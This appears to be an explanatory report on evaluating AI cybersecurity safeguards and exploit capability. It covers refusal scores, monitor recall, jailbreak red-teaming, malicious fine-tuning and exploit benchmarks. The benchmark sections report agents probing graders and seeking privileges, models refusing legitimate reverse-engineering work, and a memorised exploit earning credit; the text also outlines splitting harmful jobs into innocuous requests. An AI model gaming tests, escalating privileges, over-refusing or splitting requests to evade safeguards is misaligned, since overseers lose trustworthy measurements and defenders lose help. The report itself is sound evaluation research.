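By September 2026, OpenAI had added agent tasks modelled on real cybersecurity sessions, which it considers much more realistic than its earlier synthetic ones. It scores each run from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed). The table shows the average scores alongside results from a test on adversarial prompts, which OpenAI's automated attackers wrote to get past earlier models' refusals. All figures are for the model without outside monitors.

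| Model | Real chats | Synthetic agent tasks | Agent tasks modelled on real use | Adversarial cyber prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.963 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on real chats but refused only 59% of the adversarial prompts. Ranking the models by their chat scores alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for resistance to attack. However, the adversarial scores exaggerate the difference because the attackers had targeted Astra's predecessors. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. That makes the improvement more credible, though an attacker who adapts to Astra itself would probably succeed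 more often than a fixed set of prompts.

### Requests with no agreed right answer

Refusal tests need a correct answer for every request, but many cybersecurity requests don't have one. A program's owner and a criminal may ask for an exploit in the same words, and the model usually cannot check who has permission.

Developers deal with this by sorting requests into levels. OpenAI distinguished three for GPT-5.3-Codex:

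- Low-risk dual use, such as educational questions and routine security work, gets full help.
- High-risk dual use, such as complex exploitation or scanning on a large scale, gets a limited answer unless the user has suitable access.
- Harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing data or deploying malware, get a refusal.

IT Brief describes a similar scheme at Anthropic, with levels for prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign requests.

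The line between allowed and blocked requests can move quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code. In July, Opus 5 allowed them for everyone because Anthropic wanted to help programmers write more secure code. Opus 5 still blocked searches in compiled programs, where the original code is not visible, because attackers do this more often than defenders, though Anthropic conceded that some people have innocent reasons to do it. A benchmark that labelled the source-code requests harmful in June would have had to relabel them legitimate in July, and a model's score would have changed even if its behaviour had not.

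Specialists also disagree about individual cases. In one exercise, OpenAI considered only the reported errors by its monitor that two expert labellers both confirmed, which were 132 of 279. Some of the other reports may have been wrong, but OpenAI acknowledges that experts can dispute a label even when they share a written policy. Differences of a point or two between models on dual-use requests may therefore reflect the labels more than the models.

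### Harm in small pieces

Labelling every request correctly can still miss the harm when someone divides a harmful job into ordinary programming tasks. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for a complete malicious program, but the program has ten unremarkable parts and the model answers 98% of requests for each part. If the answers are independent, the user will get all ten parts about 82% of the time, compared with 2% for the direct request. A grader who checks each of those answers separately might find no mistakes.

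To divide the work, the user must know which parts are needed and how to fit them together. This requirement probably limits how much the approach helps novices, but it is less of an obstacle to professionals, who mainly want to save time. OpenAI listed the approach among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and called it under-studied.

The natural defence against attacks spread over many requests is to look at a user's activity over time. OpenAI adds up warning signs for each account, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks. Testing this defence would require long simulated histories from both malicious and honest users, which no set of single prompts can provide.

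### Monitors around the model

In a hosted product, refusal training is only the first safeguard. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If so, a slower model that can reason about OpenAI's policy assigns the content a risk level and determines whether to block it. OpenAI may then send risky traffic to a weaker model or restrict the account. Astra adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it generates text. When they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the output until a separate check finishes.

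Evaluators describe a monitor by its recall, the share of dangerous content it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. OpenAI tuned the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On a difficult set of examples, the slower monitor had a recall of 77.8% on users' prompts and 88.8% on the model's responses. Its precision was only 37.1% on prompts and 24.1% on responses, so about three in four alarms about responses were false. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous cases.

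The examples included earlier misses and borderline requests, so recall is probably higher on ordinary traffic. Precision may be lower, because real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 89 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 89 correct alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of about 8%. Someone has to deal with every alarm, and OpenAI warned that false ones could delay the discovery of real attackers.

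### The same model with different access

OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much the released system can differ from the underlying model. Ordinary users get standard access, while "Daybreak Blue" gives vetted defenders more freedom for authorised security work. OpenAI measured how often the model completed several kinds of task under each type of access.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
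|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is usable, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. Astra's skill is the same in both cases, so the difference of almost 90 points comes from access. Using the 92% figure from a capability test would overstate what most users can get, while using the 2.4% figure from a refusal test would understate what the model can do.

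The lower figure, 2.4%, can also be read in two ways. It means that the safeguards nearly always work if the person asking is a criminal with an ordinary account, but that the system fails to help almost 98% of the time if that person is an honest security engineer. OpenAI designed the comparison to check that its safeguards leave room for defensive work, so the result does not show how well standard access holds up against someone trying to defeat it.

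Daybreak Blue still has safeguards. In a separate test of a wide range of cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%. But anyone who obtains a vetted account gets far more help with exploits, so much of the protection depends on checking identities and preventing account theft. OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Refusal rates don't measure how often an impostor would pass the vetting.

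In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, initially for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5's cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model. Yet Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks in Anthropic's tests, where classifiers blocked its responses and nobody tried to evade them.

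Outside such tests, when the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it under its own rules, and the user is told of the switch. This complicates the usual count of requests answered and refused, because a blocked harmful request may still get a response. Since Opus 4.8 was already available, Fable 5 adds little risk when the switch works. The added risk comes mainly from harmful requests that the classifiers miss.

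The classifiers inconvenience some honest users more than others. Anthropic reported at launch that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But it had deliberately made them broad, and most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would encounter them constantly while a web developer might never notice them. Over-refusal rates for each profession would be more informative than an average over all users.

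### What red-teaming has found

Ordinary refusal tests use fixed requests, but an attacker can learn from each failure. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how much effort they needed and how often they succeeded. The most serious finding is usually a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many banned requests with little change. The table compares some recent results.

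| System | Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, tested with earlier models | Red-teamers seeking universal jailbreaks | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial universal jailbreaks |
| The same monitor | Red-teamers looking for content it should have blocked | 2,151 hours | 132 confirmed misses |
| GPT-5.3-Codex with its monitor | UK AISI | About 10 hours | 1 universal jailbreak |
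| Claude Fable 5 | Bug-bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | 1 sample task completed, no new universal jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours | No sample task completed |

The six complete jailbreaks in the first row took an average of 229 hours each, but UK AISI needed about ten hours to develop one. OpenAI observed that skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent more time and found none. The number of hours is therefore a weak measure of a safeguard's strength unless the report also describes who did the testing.

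UK AISI's jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of banned cyber requests when given 200 attempts at each. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would work about 0.75% of the time. Someone who needed hundreds of attempts would give the monitor many chances to flag the account, which was part of OpenAI's case for releasing the model. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because jailbreaks would be hard to find and users who found one would still face detection and enforcement.

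Fable 5's result looks stronger. If its testers had found universal jailbreaks at the average rate of the first campaign on GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor, they would have found about four in 1,000 hours on average, with only about a 1% chance of finding none. This comparison assumes that the testers and tasks were similar, which is doubtful. Anthropic also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

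Safeguards that resist universal jailbreaks can still fail against narrower ones. SC Media reported that Trajectory Labs, testing Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, exploited a Firefox vulnerability after five days of work. To compare such findings, Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report suspected cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

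On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred access by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone within days of Fable 5's launch. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a reported narrow jailbreak. In the demonstration it had seen, the technique identified a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models could identify them without any bypass.

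This argument was about marginal risk, and the demonstration supported it. But the demonstration covered only what its makers chose to try, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a mild interpretation. The government lifted the controls on June 30. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that Anthropic trained an improved classifier and that government testers confirmed it blocked the demonstrated technique. That check is useful for the known technique, but it cannot show how well the system would block a new one.

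For Astra, OpenAI gave its own red-teamers advantages that outsiders would lack, including access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip, not counting the attackers' computing power. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer led to successful exploits on the benchmark OpenAI used to check them.

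Four private companies also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI first checks whether a technique gets the model to give banned help, then how much of the model's ability remains. This is better than counting refusals because a jailbreak that leaves the model too confused to write a working exploit is of little use to an attacker. However, OpenAI can then report "no jailbreaks" in a system card even if the model gave some banned answers.

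### When users can remove the safeguards

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because users can run the model themselves and train it to stop refusing. A refusal test of the released version still shows what a casual user will get. But a test of the risk from a determined user has to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and tried to improve its dangerous skills.

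OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges.

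The altered gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. Compared with other downloadable models, it may have raised biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This is much better evidence about an open release than a refusal rate, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. It is still a lower bound on what the model could be made to do, since later users may have better training methods, more data or better tools. The comparison with other downloadable models can also hide a growing total risk, because the baseline rises as those models improve. The conclusion applies to gpt-oss in August 2025, not to the stronger open code models that followed.

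Some later testing of open models has gone back to measuring refusals. In September 2025, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights are public. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This gap matters to a company choosing a model for a public chatbot, but less to a skilled attacker, who could retrain an open model to comply even if it had refused every request in the test.

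Malicious fine-tuning takes a lot of work to do well, and a small group that publishes a code model may not be able to repeat OpenAI's study. Removing refusals and rerunning the capability tests takes far less, and it would at least keep a developer from mistaking a model's refusals for inability. The result would depend on how good the capability tests are.

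## Cyber capability tests on single tasks

Most cyber capability tests give the model one technical task with a result that a program can check, such as recovering a hidden string or crashing specific software. Evaluators usually switch off the model's safeguards first. The tests range from solving puzzles written for human competitions to building working attacks on the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Developers have moved through this range quickly, dropping each test once their best models had nearly mastered it.

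### Security puzzles and known web flaws

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) hides a string, the flag, behind a weakness in a program, a server or an encryption scheme. The model receives the program or a connection to the server and succeeds if it submits the flag. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts 40 such challenges in Cybench, a widely used academic set, and 200 in the NYU CTF Benchmark.

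OpenAI chose its own set of challenges from public competitions and, by February 2026, reported results only for the professional level. It required every solution at that level to chain at least two exploitation steps, and it excluded challenges that a player could solve by copying a textbook example. The model worked on a Linux computer with common attack tools. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

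GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on these challenges, but it completed 80% of OpenAI's harder emulated-network scenarios, up from the predecessor's 53%. By September, OpenAI had retired the challenges as saturated.

CVE-Bench uses 40 real flaws in web applications instead of invented puzzles. OpenAI gave the model a general description of the goal but no source code or description of the flaw. To succeed, the model had to find the flaw by probing the application from outside, then exploit it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best agents completed at most 13% of the tasks in the benchmark's original results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts and GPT-5.2-Codex in 87%. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, three times each, so the gap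 between the two models is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI retired this test too, and had already cautioned that web flaws matter less to serious attackers than flaws in operating systems.

### Finding flaws in large codebases

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a project's source code and a description of the flaw, and it must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The best early score was about 20%. By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because the strongest models were scoring at or near the maximum.

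*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the name of the faulty function out of its task descriptions, because a real bug hunter would have to find that function. Its 344 tasks come from three large programs: V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome; SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox; and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The description gives the model the part of the source code to examine, the type of flaw to look for and the error to expect. The model has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it may not use fuzzing, the standard technique of feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs.

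GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 39% and Claude Opus 4.6 31%. GLM-5, the best of three downloadable models, solved under 4%. GPT-5.5 did far better on the Linux kernel (77%) than on the browser engines V8 (48%) and SpiderMonkey (44%). A program can reach the kernel through a well-defined set of commands, whereas many browser flaws appear only after the engine has optimised code in a particular way. A benchmark built from one kind of software could therefore give a quite different impression of the same model.

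### Reverse engineering

Attackers and defenders often have only a program's binary, the machine code that a computer runs, without the source code that people wrote. Reverse engineering means working out what such a program does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have used are in products from vendors that do not release source code.

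The SRE-Bench benchmark has 262 binaries made from 19 programs that experts wrote for it. The programs include games, file compressors, network software, device firmware and imitation malware that does no real damage. The experts compiled each program in several ways and added protections against analysis to some versions. The model receives the binary, standard analysis tools and, for some programs, aids such as a player's manual. Each binary has six objectives, and a full solution must meet all six. For the malware, the model has to reverse the infection without damaging the user's files.

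| Model | Fully solved with public safeguards | Solved within four attempts, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% of 181 gradable binaries | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% of 254 | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% of 223 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% of 256 | Not tested |

Protections made the largest difference. On otherwise identical binaries, they cut Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 objectives to 0.32, but Astra's by only 0.10. In a test of only unprotected programs, the two models would have looked about equally good.

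### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but attackers usually want to make the target run instructions of their choice, which is called arbitrary code execution. To do this in V8, they have to turn the flaw into controlled access to memory and then escape the sandbox, a walled-off region that limits the damage.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets with each of 41 known V8 flaws. The model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixed it, a short description, and working builds with debugging tools, but no input that triggers the flaw. Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 steps, and a program checks each one automatically:

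- two steps for running the faulty code
- three for triggering the flaw
- four for controlling memory inside the sandbox
- five for locating, reading and changing memory outside it
- two for taking control of the program, ending with arbitrary code execution.

Under the public scoring rule, the evaluator pools the steps a model completed in all its attempts at a flaw. The flaw scores 1 if any attempt achieved arbitrary code execution. Otherwise, it scores the number of different steps completed, divided by 16. The benchmark score is the average:

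score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₁) / 41.

Partial credit makes the score informative about weak models, but it also lets very different models get similar scores. The table compares two hypothetical models.

| Imaginary model | Calculation | ExploitBench score | Share of flaws fully exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully exploits 20 flaws and only runs the faulty code (2 steps) for the other 21 | (20 + 21 × 2/16) / 41 | 55.2% | 48.8% |
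| Completes all 9 steps up to the sandbox for every flaw but never escapes | (41 × 9/16) / 41 | 56.3% | 0% |

The model that never finishes an exploit has a slightly higher average score, although the other model would be far more dangerous. A developer who reports the average should therefore also report the number of full exploits.

For each task, ExploitGym gives the model source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must build an exploit that runs unauthorised code on a separate target and retrieves a secret string. An AI agent then checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. There is no partial credit, so a model that gains full control of memory but never runs its own code scores zero. The benchmark had 898 tasks when Wang and colleagues published it in May 2026. The current version has 869: 502 in ordinary applications, 181 in V8 and 186 in the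 Linux kernel.

The table gives ExploitGym's first results, with a two-hour limit per task. Wang and colleagues turned off standard defences such as the V8 sandbox for the main test, then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Secret string retrieved by any route | Intended flaw exploited | Still exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
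| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The best model exploited the intended flaw in only 17% of the tasks, but the highest possible score is unknown because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The total also doesn't show that the models' ranking varied by target. Mythos Preview led on applications and V8, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws to Mythos Preview's 12.

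### From no full exploits to a perfect score

Older tests had become too easy to show how far apart the leading models were. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. The research group Epoch AI found that near-saturated benchmarks had hidden much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 until ExploitBench and ExploitGym helped reveal it.

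In ExploitBench's first results, from May 2026, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the standard set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control of memory inside the sandbox for 16 flaws, more than any other public model, but never escaped it. These results include no other Gemini model, so they are weak evidence about Google's newer ones. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

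Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, from July, falls between these two points. It also covers two tests that Anthropic helped build. In OSS-Fuzz, the model searches about 830 parts of open-source projects for new flaws, without hints about where they are, and tries to exploit them. In the Firefox test, it starts from known crashes in an old version and has to produce a working exploit, with some of the browser's protections missing.

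| Model | ExploitBench score | Full exploits in all ExploitBench runs | OSS-Fuzz targets with any success | Full exploits in OSS-Fuzz | Firefox exploits in 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 | 38.5% | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 99 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 | 80% | 13 | 221 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 was much better at exploiting them. A test that ended once the model triggered a crash, as CyberGym does, would have missed most of the difference.

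Astra's 100% is not strictly comparable with these scores. OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic used three of its five, chosen at random, and extra attempts can only increase the number of steps credited. The developers also ran the tests differently. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 78% and 100%.

### When the model has seen the answer

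The software flaws used in ExploitBench are public, and so are expert accounts of how to exploit some of them. OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's score and gave one task as an example. Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 but could not build a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used it to achieve arbitrary code execution. ExploitBench's checks confirmed that the code ran but did not identify which flaw Astra had exploited, so Astra got full credit.

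A flaw the model remembers is as useful as one it works out for itself if the attacker's target runs old software. The score is misleading mainly as evidence about new flaws, which the model cannot have memorised. Lee and Brumley designed their checks to defeat simple copying by changing memory locations between rounds, and 429 submissions in the main runs contained fixed addresses that earned no credit. But Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they cannot rule out memorisation in every case, and random addresses don't stop a model from recalling a technique.

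Recognising a program can help a model even on a task it has never seen. Spence and colleagues tested this with three file compressors: a small new program of about 1,100 lines, a version of the public program gzip with about 200 lines changed, and a new program of realistic size. They compiled each one in eight ways. GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions of the small program and of the gzip variant, but only three of the realistic program. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions of the realistic program, at an average cost of about $31, compared with $2 for the gzip variant. Three programs are too few for a general estimate, but the result suggests that lightly editing public code is a poor way to make a fresh test.

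In response, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Astra still achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits. Memory of old flaws therefore cannot explain all of Astra's lead. However, the new set is internal, so outsiders cannot check it, and it will stop testing later models on unseen flaws once they train on data from that summer.

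Other groups have used the same approach. Cheng and colleagues tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They kept only 12 exploits, all reported after every tested model's cutoff, and Mythos Preview was the only model to reproduce them all. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and 21 of them involve flaws the software's maintainers didn't know about. Astra solved ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

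Spence and colleagues avoid the problem in SRE-Bench by keeping its programs private and running other people's models on them. This protection took more than 5,000 hours of expert work, or over 260 hours for each of the 19 programs, which are still a small sample of the world's software.

### Graders that make mistakes

It is hard to tell whether a model has triggered the intended flaw. The simplest rule counts any crash of the vulnerable program as a success. By that rule, GPT-5.5 would have been credited with 58 of the V8 tasks in SEC-bench Pro and Opus 4.6 with 42. After checking which crashes came from the intended flaw, Lee and colleagues credited them with 49 and 23. The simple rule inflated Opus 4.6's score more because more of its crashes were unrelated to the intended flaw.

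CyberGym's rule requires a crash before the repair and none after it, and it makes the opposite mistake of rejecting correct solutions. The repaired program may still fail because it contains a closely related flaw or because something goes wrong in the test environment. When Lee and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to their own results, it rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions. GPT-5.5's Linux score would have dropped from 106 to 52. Strong models lost the most, so a developer who used this rule could have seriously underestimated the most capable system.

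Lee and colleagues instead ran each submission on the vulnerable version, the repaired version and the latest one, and had a language model interpret the results. When compared with human-corrected labels, 99.1% of the solutions the model accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct solutions. OpenAI found that the public grader for an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 183 browser flaws, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, which limited the accuracy of any score. OpenAI added an agent that reviews the tested model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the crash. The published accuracy figures come from GPT-5.5 and weaker models, so evaluators should recheck the grader whenever they test a stronger model.

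ExploitGym's judges also agreed closely with human experts. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 runs, and Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated flaws. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had each model judge its own exploits, so a model's misunderstanding of a flaw could affect both the exploit and the verdict.

ExploitBench grades submissions with a program instead of an AI judge. The program tests each submission in three rounds with different random values and gives credit for a step only if all three succeed. This makes false credit unlikely, but an exploit that succeeds in only two rounds gets no credit for that step, even though a patient attacker could use it.

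### Shortcuts and other ways in

A model can also pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. In an early version of SRE-Bench, the name of a hidden feature was still readable in a game's binary, and an agent found it with a text search. The developers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. A later audit of the main ExploitBench runs found 19 cases in which agents had tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges. The test environment blocked them all. OpenAI ran an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline throughout, partly to prevent cheating and partly to make it harder for the model to break out of the test environment.

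It is less clear how to treat an exploit that uses a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 retrieved ExploitGym's secret string this way in 90 tasks, and Mythos Preview did so in 69. Often the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for others. Wang and colleagues excluded these successes from the main score, which is sensible if the aim is to compare models on the same problem or to judge how serious one flaw is. But an attacker does not care which flaw works, so a count that includes them is more relevant to misuse. Including them also narrows the gap between the two models, with GPT-5.5 trailing Mythos Preview by 16 tasks instead of 37.

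### Budgets and weak elicitation

A test's time limit affects the score. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. With six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits throughout, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes. The shorter limit therefore understated the stronger model's ability more.

Evaluators disagree about whether to limit turns, tokens, time or cost. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool, because a time limit penalises models on slow servers and a cost limit penalises expensive ones. OpenAI limited tokens in ExploitGym but not time. Under SEC-bench Pro's 90-minute limit, Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of 344 tasks. On V8, it solved 22% of all tasks but 61% of those it finished, compared with 48% for GPT-5.5. The tasks it finished may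 have been easier, so 61% probably overstates its ability, but an attacker with a whole day would not face the 90-minute limit.

Reasoning effort can matter even more than time. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 5.8% of SRE-Bench on a single attempt at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort. Someone who saw only the medium result might have concluded that the model could barely do reverse engineering.

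A model may also give up before it reaches any limit. Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws in ExploitGym, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often quit after deciding that a flaw was unusable. Lee and Brumley noticed that many failed runs on ExploitBench ended with turns to spare and concluded that the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning, not time. That is plausible, but quitting early could produce the same pattern. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses ExploitBench to examine how decisions to stop affect measured ability.

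Telling the model to continue does not always improve its results. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview's full exploits dropped slightly, from 18 to 16. GPT-5.5 produced its only full exploit when run in OpenAI's own coding tool, at about a fifth of the usual cost per run. A capability estimate should therefore draw on several set-ups, because the best one for one model may lower another's results.

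Refusals are another source of error. With public safeguards on, Astra produced gradable work for only 181 of SRE-Bench's 262 binaries, mainly because it refused many of the others. It fully solved 149, which is 82% of the gradable binaries but 57% of the whole set. With safeguards off and a more generous set-up, it solved 88% on a single attempt. The 82% is also a poor basis for comparison with other models because Astra had no gradable results for games or firmware, so its average covers a different mix of tasks.

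### What a high score implies about misuse

If the grader is sound, a verified exploit is strong evidence that the model can do that piece of work under the test's conditions, even if it fails on other attempts. A failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, for the reasons above. A high score on exploit tests is most directly relevant to N-day attacks, in which someone studies a published patch and attacks people who have not installed it. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, users have less time to update.

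The cost of an attack matters as well as its success rate. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw of the kind in ExploitBench, a rough measure of what the skill is worth. Mythos Preview's runs averaged about $204 each. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs and for adapting a successful exploit, but the difference is large enough to suggest that exploits could become much cheaper.

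The scores leave out much of what an attack requires. Lee and Brumley do not test whether a model can turn an exploit into a usable weapon, evade security software or cope with an unknown version of the target. They warn against reading their results as a rate of successful attacks. ExploitBench also targets only V8, while a full browser has further layers of protection. OpenAI acknowledged that its puzzles test only attack paths prepared in advance. The scores also do not measure uplift, because the tests have no comparison group.

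Defenders need most of the same skills. A software company ranking its bug reports should probably put a bug that a model can turn into arbitrary code execution ahead of one that only causes a crash. Analysts use reverse engineering to find out what malware does, so Astra's refusals on SRE-Bench would have obstructed some legitimate work. Building and running SEC-bench Pro uncovered three real browser flaws, two of them previously unknown. One allowed an escape from the V8 sandbox, and Google fixed it and paid a $20,000 bounty.

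## Cyber capability tests on whole operations and real targets

A working exploit is only one part of most intrusions. Someone who wants a company's payroll records also has to learn which machines are on its network, obtain passwords, move from one machine to another and recognise the right database. Evaluators test models on these longer operations in emulated networks called cyber ranges, and some now also let models attack real software in a laboratory.

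### How a cyber range differs from a CTF

In a CTF, evaluators give the model one program or server and tell it that there is a weakness to find. In a range, they give it a goal, such as reaching a particular file, and often a foothold on one machine. The model has to work out which other machines matter, and some apparent openings do not help it reach the goal. Evaluators record whether the model reached the goal or how many steps toward it the model completed.

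Errors compound over many steps. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time will complete all ten only about 35% of the time if it can't recover from a failure. A model that detects its mistakes and tries another approach will do much better, so a range tests planning and recovery far more than a puzzle does.

UK AISI began by adapting public CTFs. As Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), the institute found them unrealistic, too simple for advanced AI and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Its own designs call for several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software, although its first published range results came from undefended networks.

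### OpenAI's range for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on the 15 scenarios then in its cyber range. The model had to plan an attack from an abstract goal, then exploit and chain together the kinds of weaknesses likely to exist on real networks. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if any run succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios (80%), compared with 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex.

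Four of the scenarios were new. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four and GPT-5.3-Codex passed two, which accounts for half of the gap between the models. On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. OpenAI also reported a pass rate of 47% for GPT-5.2-Thinking, or seven out of 15, but listed no result for it on the four new scenarios. Its pass rate on the other 11 was 64%.

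Passing a scenario takes only one success in 16 runs, so a model with a 5% chance of success per run would pass 56% of the time. The 80% figure is therefore the share of scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete at least occasionally.

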